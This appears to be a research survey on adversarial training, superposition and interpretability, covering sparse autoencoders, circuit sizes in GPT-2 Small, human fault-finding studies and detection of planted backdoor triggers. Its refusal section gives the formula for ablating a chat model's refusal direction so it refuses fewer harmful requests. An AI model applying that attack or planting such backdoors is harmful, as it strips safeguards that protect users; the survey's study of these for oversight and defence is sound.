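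Still, the hypothesis predicted the direction of the result, which is some evidence for it. In a further experiment, images altered by PGD activated an average of 351 SAE features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker, one-step attack hardly changed the number. The increase under PGD could also mean that the SAE needs more features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on. The paper also wrongly gives the last stage 2,048 dimensions, whereas a ResNet-18 has 512 there.

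### The 70 weak features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the toy-model result based on Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile. If adversarial training makes a network stop representing these features, it has fewer to pack into the same number of units.

Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, at four levels of sparsity. All four levels came from a range where adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features, so the results don't show how general the effect is. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest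 levels.

The choice of 6.0 and 0.2 largely determined in advance which features the network would drop. At the highest level of sparsity, each feature is present in 10% of inputs. When present, a strong feature averages 5.7 and a weak one 0.19. A typical input contains about three strong features, which give it a length of about 9.4. The attack budget is 10% of this, or 0.94, nearly five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. An attacker could erase all seven or so weak features in a typical input with little more than half the budget, but the whole budget would change a single strong feature by only about a sixth.

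Dropping a weak feature also adds very little to the loss. Training minimises squared reconstruction error, so leaving out a weak feature adds at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Under attack, the network can't detect whether a weak feature is really present, and representing it gives the attacker another way to disturb the strong ones.

The robust network kept all 30 strong features in only 20 units, so it still had superposition. The amplitudes did not guarantee that it would keep every strong feature or drop every weak one. The contrast with the standard network may be smaller than the counts suggest. Elimadi counts a feature as kept if its weight vector has a length of at least 0.01. With a length of 0.02, the network would return only 0.04% of the feature's value, so some features could count as kept even though the network barely represents them.

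In another experiment, all the features had the same strength, so differences in strength could not affect the result. The robust network again dropped more features than the standard one. This supports the claim that adversarial training reduces the number of features this toy network represents, but not that it selectively removes fragile ones. The toy network also only reconstructs its input, so it has no equivalent of a fragile pattern that helps identify a class. A next test could vary the features' strengths gradually to find the point at which the network stops representing them.

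### Counting effective features

The test that Bereska proposed in 2024, of whether more vulnerable networks have more superposition, requires a measure that works without knowing the true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, derive one from SAE activations. They add up each learned feature's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

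$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, so four equally used features in two neurons score 2. In toy models, where the researchers knew the true arrangement, scores from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with scores calculated from the weights.

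Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased superposition in some cases and reduced it in others, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to a factor of two when the network had to distinguish two classes. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

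They explain this by the network's spare capacity. Suppose a large network only has to tell a 0 from a 1. It can represent many stable features of each digit, such as the hole in a 0 or its lack of a long straight stroke, so an attacker can't change the answer by disturbing just one. A small network that has to distinguish ten digits has no room for extra features, so it can become more robust only by dropping its most fragile ones and representing fewer overall.

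This account is plausible, but Bereska and colleagues did not identify which features the networks gained or lost. Some results don't fit it neatly. With three classes, the number of features rose under moderate adversarial training and then fell under stronger training. Some fully connected networks also had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training removed up to half of the effective features in the early layers, left the number in the middle layers about the same, and increased the number in the late layers by up to a factor of four. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the late layers disappeared. Across four widths, wider networks showed larger overall increases. But the overall figure weights each layer by its number of parameters, and most of a ResNet-18's parameters are in the late layers, so the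 figure mainly reflects changes in those layers.

The measure can also rise without the network gaining any features. In the example with four features, F goes from 2.6 to 4 if the network starts using them equally. Larger activations may also raise the measure. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with a fixed penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. If all activations double, this penalty doubles but the squared reconstruction error quadruples, so training favors activating extra features. Gorton and Lewis rescaled activations before training their SAEs, but Bereska and colleagues don't list this step in their settings. If adversarial training enlarged the activations in late layers, that could explain part of the fourfold increase.

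### Why the two ResNet-18 results can differ

One study therefore suggests less superposition throughout a robust ResNet-18, and the other suggests more of it in the late layers. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. If Bereska and colleagues are right, adversarial training should be more likely to remove features there.

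The two measures can also rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. In the earlier example, an SAE reconstructed one layer better because that layer used 8 of its 64 features on each image, while the other used 16. If the second layer has only 32 features in total, and each layer uses its features equally often, the first has 64 effective features and the second has 32. The first layer would then have less superposition by the reasoning of Gorton and Lewis, because its reconstruction error is lower, but more by the measure of Bereska and colleagues, because it has more effective features.

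Adversarial training could plausibly make a network represent more features in total but use fewer of them on any one image. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether this happens. We can't yet reliably tell from either result how many features an adversarially trained image classifier represents.

### How attacks use the arrangement of features

If attacks exploit interference between features, a network could become more robust without representing fewer features, by arranging them so that they interfere less harmfully. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement in a simple classifier. Each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network must compress the evidence for k classes into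 a layer with only m dimensions. Because the rule for the correct class is known exactly, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

For an attack from class j to class k with an l2 budget, they proved that the most effective perturbation is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Each part of the input should therefore change in proportion to its direction's overlap with w_k − w_j, even if it is evidence for some third class.

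For example, suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 then pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the attack is zero, and changing the evidence for class 3 doesn't help the attacker. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and reducing the evidence for class 3 helps. For an input consisting of one unit of evidence for class 1, the change needed to reach the boundary with class 2 is 0.71 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second. Both networks represent three features in two dimensions, but the second is easier to attack in this way.

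Perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted by the theory, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When patterns in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the features were uncorrelated. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In this task, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

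Stevinson and colleagues then trained transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. For instance, a perturbation that made a network classify a truck as a car also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse". The table shows how well the predictions correlated with real attacks at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, and how accurate the networks were.

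| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference evidently shaped the attacks when the layer was narrow. But widening the layer to ten dimensions, one for each class, hardly improved accuracy under attack. At most about 20% of the originally correct answers could have stayed correct under attack with two dimensions, and at most about 15% with ten. So superposition among the classes in this layer can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable. The main reason might be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but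 not necessary.

They leave the effect of adversarial training to future work, but their theory allows a network to become more robust while keeping the same number of features or even gaining some. This would fit both the late layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and the toy networks that were more robust than their number of features predicted.

### Whether fewer features are easier to understand

Even where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the network may not be easier to read, because neurons can respond to several unrelated features without any superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both of them. Removing features from a crowded layer would reduce interference, but it would not necessarily align the remaining features with the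 neurons so that each neuron responds to only one.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced the number of effective features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that each feature has to spread over several neurons to survive, which leaves less room for others. If so, dropout leaves the network with fewer features but makes its individual neurons harder to interpret. Adversarial training could have a similar effect if it favours redundant representations, though nobody has shown that it does.

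An overseer can use an SAE to look for features that don't line up with neurons, but more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee more interpretable features. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of two SAE designs in which one reconstructed a language model's activations more accurately. People who didn't know which design had produced a feature found the two sets about equally interpretable. So the fact that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust ResNet-18s better is weak evidence that a person would understand those networks' features more easily. A similar blind comparison of features from robust and standard networks would test this.

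Engstrom and colleagues found that single coordinates in the penultimate layer of robust networks corresponded to concepts such as stripes, which is some of the best evidence for readable features. But the number of features in that layer may not fall, because it is close to where Bereska and colleagues saw the number of effective features increase. The two groups used different networks and data, so this is only suggestive. It fits a simpler explanation, that adversarial training makes features easier to recognise by replacing patterns people can't see with ones they can, whether or not there are fewer features. Bereska and colleagues mention this possibility but did not measure interpretability.

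Having fewer features could also be a disadvantage for an overseer. If a network stops using a fragile feature, the overseer has one fewer thing to check. But the remaining features include any strong spurious ones, such as a green background behind a horse, and a lower count doesn't show how much the network relies on them.

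## Circuits in adversarially trained language models

Having fewer features to represent would help an overseer most if a smaller part of the network were then enough to explain a given behaviour. Elimadi left open whether the reduction in superposition seen in toy models makes real models easier to interpret, then tested part of that question on a small language model. The answer depended on how closely the explanation had to reproduce the behaviour.

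### Attacking embeddings instead of text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't perturb text directly because there is no intermediate value between the tokens "cat" and "car". An attacker can swap tokens instead, but has to search a vocabulary of tens of thousands at each position. Repeating that search at every training step takes too much computation.

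The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of learned numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). Embeddings can change gradually, so PGD works on them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) found that attacking embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation than attacking tokens, and that the robustness gained can carry over to attacks on the text itself. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why. In a simplified model, an upper bound on the error under input attacks falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings, though the error itself may not.

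Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed it for faults that developers don't know how to trigger. Developers may be unable to find the input that sets off a harmful behaviour, but they may be able to push the activations towards it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes out a version for a prompt x with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ:

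$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g is the part after it. The attack looks for a δ that makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training adjusts the weights to do the reverse.

The image results don't carry over to language models, because the gradient for one token is a list of 768 numbers with no spatial layout and can't be viewed as a picture. Researchers can combine the numbers into a single score per word and highlight words by score, but the highlighted sentence is about equally readable whether or not the model is robust.

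Faithfulness can still be tested. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) used LIME, an attribution method that fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of a sentence. On three sentiment datasets, deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered confidence more in an adversarially trained BERT (an older language model) than in a standard one. As with deleted pixels, a model that is simply more sensitive to missing words would give the same result.

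### Measuring a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that reproduces a given behaviour by itself. The graph of GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLPs, which process each token separately. Its 32,491 edges carry the output of one component to the input of a later one.

A common test behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers score it by the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". They also prepare a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, which favours "Tom". To test a subgraph, they run the original prompt but hold every edge outside the subgraph at the value it has on the corrupted prompt. If Y is the score, the faithfulness of a subgraph with k edges is

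$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{subgraph}_k)-Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose the full model scores 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A subgraph that scores 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90%. One that scores 0 doesn't distinguish between the names, but still has a faithfulness of 50%.

Nobody can test every subgraph, so researchers rank the edges and keep the top k. A popular method, EAP-IG, ranks each edge by the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the average gradient of the score along a path from one prompt to the other. Because EAP-IG doesn't test every subgraph, the size of the circuit it finds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

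### Standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi started from the released GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained seven copies further on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy received ordinary training. The other six minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under a ten-step PGD attack on the embeddings:

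$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

The weight α was 0.2 or 0.5, and the l2 budget for each token was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of an embedding. Elimadi began with a trained model because an earlier attempt to train from scratch had produced a standard model that chose the right name only 55.4% of the time.

Two of the six robust models failed a check for gradient masking, because the ten-step attack hurt their performance noticeably more than a one-step attack did. The main comparison uses the most robust of the remaining four, which was trained with the largest budget and an α of 0.5. Attacks raised its loss by 0.36 and the standard model's by 1.64, which means they cut the typical probability of the correct next token by factors of about 1.4 and 5. The robust model identified the indirect object with 99.4% accuracy, and the standard model with 99.6%.

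To compare the models' features, Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the activations entering the eighth block. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower in the robust model, a small difference but consistent across three random seeds. On the name prompts, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant tokens in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the standard one. In the robust model, 276 features were needed to account for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the standard one.

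The circuit results were less uniform. Each model's subgraphs were tested at a fixed set of edge counts, and the table shows the smallest count that reached a given faithfulness. The last two columns come from a second pair of models trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text.

| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust | Standard (FineWeb) | Robust (FineWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
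| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The other three robust models that passed the masking check also had the advantage at high faithfulness, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. The standard model's advantage at 70% is less certain, since it reversed on FineWeb and disappeared for one of the other robust models.

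### Why the answer depends on the threshold

The faithfulness of the main pair at each size shows where the difference comes from.

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's top 1,000 edges account for most of its faithfulness score, and the next 7,000 add only four points. Thousands of weak edges apparently supply the rest of the score. The robust model's score rises more slowly at first but has no such plateau. Adversarial training may remove many weak contributions, as it removes weak features in the toy model, but nobody has checked which edges disappear.

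Which threshold matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A threshold of 85% may be enough for a rough account of how the model picks the name, and at that level robust training doesn't make the circuit smaller. An overseer who wants to rule out a meaningful contribution from the rest of the network needs a much higher threshold, where robust training could make the circuit much smaller. But even 1,000 edges are far more than a person can easily follow, and a count of edges doesn't show whether anyone would understand what they do.

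The size of the reduction in edges is also uncertain. The grid is coarse, so "4,000 against 1,000" means that the standard model crosses the faithfulness threshold between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model between 512 and 1,000. The true ratio could be anything from 2 to almost 8. The standard model had already reached a faithfulness of 0.89 at 2,000 edges, and on its plateau a tiny change in faithfulness moves the crossing a long way.

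The robust model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, saw much larger swings on single prompts and proposed a "pessimistic" score, which gives a circuit the worst result at its own size or any larger one. By that rule, the robust model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95% and the standard model needs 16,000, so the robust model's advantage falls from eightfold to twofold at 95% but stays fourfold at 90%.

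Both models also have a faithfulness of about −0.97 when only one, two or four edges are kept, although a nearly empty subgraph should score close to 0 under the stated definition. Elimadi suggests that the negative values come from edges with harmful effects. The calculation may instead have divided by the clean score without subtracting the corrupted one. Swapping the names roughly reverses the score, so an empty subgraph would then score near −1. If so, the reported 70% corresponds to about 85% under the stated definition, and the reported 90% to about 95%. The robust model would still have the smaller circuit at the top of the scale, but the standard model would have the smaller one at 85%. Elimadi plans to release the code, which should settle this.

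### How far to trust the circuit sizes

Elimadi ran EAP-IG once per model, on 200 prompts, without resampling them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits can change when the prompts are resampled. They resampled 100 times for each of three tasks and three models, then divided the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, because two circuits can contain different edges and still be about the same size, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison on new prompts.

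Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depend on the wording of the prompts. When GPT-2 Small chose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits for two groups of sentence templates shared almost no edges. Elimadi's prompts mix two orders of names, so the standard model's larger circuit could partly combine several smaller ones. A robust model that used the same edges for both orders would need fewer in total. Measuring the circuit for each order separately would show whether this explains the difference in size.

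The discovery method may also favour the robust model. EAP-IG uses gradients along a path between two sets of embeddings, and adversarial training probably makes the model respond more smoothly to changes in embeddings. Its ranking of edges could then be more accurate for the robust model, which would make that model's circuit look smaller even if the smallest possible circuits were the same size. EAP-IG can miss small circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from ACDC, a slower method that removes edges and measures the effect, kept 79% to 99% of the accuracy of four language models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. Elimadi also tried EAP-GP, but it worked worse than EAP-IG on both models. Running ACDC on the same pair would be a better check.

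A high faithfulness score also doesn't mean the circuit could do the task on its own. The edges outside it still carry values from a prompt that is identical except for the names, so they can supply everything else about the sentence. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit for the same task in Llama 3.2 1B that includes 371 of 528 components. The circuit's faithfulness score was 1.00 when the other components kept their corrupted values, and 0.35 when they were set to zero.

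In Elimadi's second task, the models had to continue a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The score, which is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones, fell from 0.67 in the standard model to 0.44 in the robust one, and the drop grew with robustness. The robust model's circuit needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness and the standard model's needed 8,000, but both needed 256 to reach 90%. Since the robust model is worse at this task, its smaller circuit may just reflect a weaker ability. Elimadi therefore doesn't count the task as evidence, so the remaining evidence covers only one behaviour in one small model.

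### How reliable the SAE measures are

The SAE results are more consistent than the circuit results, but it's less clear what they mean. As robustness increased across the six robust models, the number of active features on the name prompts fell steadily, but reconstruction error did not. At each of the three budgets, the model trained with an α of 0.5 was more robust than the one trained with 0.2, yet its SAEs had slightly higher error. The SAEs for all six robust models still had lower error than those for the standard model.

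Elimadi also measured the activations without an SAE and found that their variance falls off faster across successive principal directions in more robust models. This suggests that the lower error isn't an artifact of SAE training. But it also supports the alternative to reduced superposition raised earlier, that robust training concentrates most of the variation in fewer directions.

Lower reconstruction error can come with less reliable features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same layer of the ordinary GPT-2 Small, including some with the same number of features as Elimadi's. Allowing 128 active features per token instead of 32 lowered the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased fell from about 65% to 50%, averaged over three SAE sizes. Elimadi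 allowed an average of 32 in both models, so this trade-off can't explain the difference between the two models.

Other common measures are no safer to rely on. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six quality tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them gave SAEs worse scores after more training. When Chanin compared similar SAEs, the random seed affected which one scored best on many measures. Reconstruction error separated SAEs most clearly, so it is a sensible choice for detecting a 2.65% difference. But a precise measure may not track what people care about. Chanin also compared SAEs trained on the same model, whereas Elimadi compared SAEs trained on two different models.

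The individual features an SAE learns change from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that large SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with only the random seed changed, shared just 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that reappear across seeds are easier to describe and often concern how words function in context, while the others more often respond to spelling or punctuation. Elimadi's count of active features hardly varied between seeds, so it is probably sound, but an overseer who studied the 1,196 features one by one might find a rather different list with another seed.

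SAE features can be attacked too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token in short prompts to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A well-chosen token left only 20% to 30% of the originally active features active, and even an ordinary synonym removed about 30% of them. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations still detected the prompt's topic or sentiment nearly as often as before. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly affects the SAE. But each classifier detects only one broad property, so the activations may have changed in ways the classifiers would miss. Testing the same attack on an adversarially trained model would show whether steadier activations also give steadier features.

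### Refusal in a 7-billion-parameter model

No one appears to have compared circuit sizes in standard and robust versions of a larger language model. Elimadi describes the GPT-2 comparison as the first of its kind. Scaling it up won't be easy, because Méloux and colleagues found circuits in Llama 3.2 1B to be less stable than those in GPT-2 Small. The closest evidence is about how models represent refusal of harmful requests.

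Researchers can often find a direction r in a chat model's activations by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Someone with access to the model's weights can then remove that direction from every activation x, with r scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - r\,(r^\top x)$$

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that makes a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. It compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one further trained on perturbed embeddings, and one further trained on perturbed activations in the fourth layer. The paper also measures how much of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests lies along its two main directions.

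| Version | Share in the first direction | Share in the second | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated the model's representation of refusal in two directions, while embedding-space training spread it out slightly, so adversarial training has no single effect on how a model represents refusal. Abbas and colleagues infer that concentration makes the latent-trained model easier to attack with its own refusal direction. With 520 requests, chance could produce the 3.5-point gap between this model and the released model, but not the gap between it and the embedding-trained model. A more concentrated representation might be easier for an overseer to monitor and, for the same reason, easier for an attacker to remove.

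The concentration may also have causes unrelated to robustness. Labunets (2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) studied OLMo 2 1B, another small chat model, and traced the concentration partly to training answers that repeatedly begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". More varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made the attack less effective. A fair test of adversarial training would have to train every version of the model on the same refusals.

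A direction that controls refusal may still describe it poorly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct refusal directions in three chat models, although steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused. An overseer who found one direction that worked could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

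## Finding a model's faults with the help of robustness

The last step of the optimistic argument is that an overseer can catch more of a robust model's faults than of a standard model's. Testing this requires some people to predict what a robust model will do, work out why it went wrong, or repair it, and others to attempt the same task with a standard model. Few studies have included the comparison with a standard model.

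An overseer could deploy a robust model and study it directly, or deploy a standard model and use a robust one to help examine it. The second approach avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training, but the resulting explanation may describe the robust model instead of the deployed one.

### Predicting a robust model's answers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether people could predict the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The network's final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues retrained this layer so that each class used an average of only about 39 features. They then showed crowd workers pictures of five features that the network uses for one class, along with each feature's weight. They had made each picture by altering an image until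 the feature responded strongly. The workers weren't told the class, and had to choose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to it.

The workers' majority choice was right 63.0% of the time with the sparse final layer and 35.6% of the time with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33.3%. Both layers used the same features from the same robust network, so legible features were not enough for people to predict the network. People also needed the network to use few features per class, so that five of them made up a good part of the sum.

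Wong and colleagues did not run this test on a standard network. They chose a robust one because pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to make out, so they assumed that robustness helps instead of measuring whether it does. That assumption needs a direct test, because *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports human experiments in which none of the model sizes, designs or training schemes compared made individual units easier to interpret.

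A robust network may be harder to summarise in one respect. Wong and colleagues also measured ImageNet accuracy with the final layer limited to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and then with it limited to the other features.

| Network and final layer | All features | Top ten only | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
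| Robust, ordinary layer | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Standard, sparse layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust, sparse layer | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

With a sparse layer, the top ten features preserve 97% of the standard network's accuracy but only 76% of the robust network's. Someone who understood those ten features perfectly would still miss a good part of how the robust network classifies. The difference almost disappears on a set of scene photographs with only ten classes, so it may arise only when a network must distinguish many classes.

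People can also try to predict a model's output without an explanation, by assuming it will classify images as they would. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment with images that robust classifiers disagree about, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% across the 17 models not used to make the images. Agreement did not rise significantly with a model's size, its accuracy on unaltered images or its accuracy under attack. The experiment included no standard models, so it doesn't show whether robust ones are easier to predict this way. But it suggests that choosing the most robust model available won't make an overseer's guesses more reliable.

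### Diagnosing a robust model's mistakes

Wong and colleagues also looked for the causes of mistakes in their robust network with the sparse layer. Setting a single feature to zero corrected about 26% of its errors on ImageNet. They showed crowd workers a sample of these misclassified images without the true or predicted class. Beside each image, they showed pictures of two features, one that supported the true class and one that was either the feature responsible for the error or a random one.

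The workers judged that the feature responsible for the error was present in the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. So people can often see what misled the network. But 60.1% of the time, they also judged that feature to be a better match for the image than the one that supported the true class. An overseer who didn't know that the answer was wrong might find this explanation convincing. Again, the experiment didn't include a standard network for comparison.

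In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) gave a similar task to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft. They asked the practitioners to imagine that they were about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and had to find out where it fails. Each participant examined two groups of images in turn. A small decision tree split each group by whether certain features were strong or weak, and showed the error rate in each part.

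All 14 participants could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. Several noticed features that looked irrelevant to the class, such as one for seat belts that seemed to respond to hair. Most also had ideas for fixing the problem, usually by collecting more varied photographs. The study shows that practitioners can form plausible hypotheses with this tool, but not that the hypotheses were right, because the researchers planted no faults and nobody carried out the proposed fixes. The first group also came from a set that crowd workers had found easy to describe, and no participant worked with a standard model.

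Robustness may not have provided most of the help in that study. In a separate test, 312 crowd workers looked at 1,200 visualisations of the robust network's features. Each showed photographs that activate the feature strongly, heat maps of where it responds, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. Only the altered copies depend on the network having legible gradients. Workers found the heat maps most useful in 43% of answers, the altered copies in 18%, and both in 32%.

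A medical study did include standard models. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists rated gradient maps for 100 images of each of three kinds, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease).

| Scans | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, dual batch norm |
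|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations, and "dual batch norm" training uses one set of rescaling layers for ordinary scans and another for attacked ones. Both kinds of adversarial training made the maps more useful to the radiologists, though the best average score was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

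These ratings measure whether a map points where an expert would look, which is a demanding test of legibility, but not whether the map helps anyone find a fault. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia patients by a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A map that highlighted the marker would show an overseer the fault, but a radiologist following these instructions would give it a 0.

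### Detecting planted triggers

The clearest test of the optimists' claim is a study of backdoors. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained classifier works normally on images without the trigger but gives the attacker's label to images with it. Because the researchers know which classifiers have backdoors, they can count how many backdoors people find.

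Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, treated an image with a backdoor trigger as a kind of adversarial example, so an attack on the classifier might reproduce something like the trigger. However, attacks on a standard classifier mostly produce noise. Sun et al. therefore made each suspect classifier robust without retraining it, by placing a denoiser in front and applying randomised smoothing. Smoothing combines the classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of the image.

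They then attacked this smoothed version with a large l2 budget. If the original classifier had a backdoor, the resulting images often contained dense patches with colours like the trigger's. A person could cut out such a patch, or make a new one in its main colour, and paste it onto other images. If the original classifier then assigned most of those images to one class, it probably had a backdoor.

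Fifteen people with a computer science background, in three groups of five, tried this on 50 classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned models. The group that saw attacks on the smoothed classifiers correctly identified 89% of classifiers as clean or poisoned. The group that saw attacks on the original classifiers got 68% right. The third group, which saw only attribution maps for ordinary images, got 52% right, which is close to chance.

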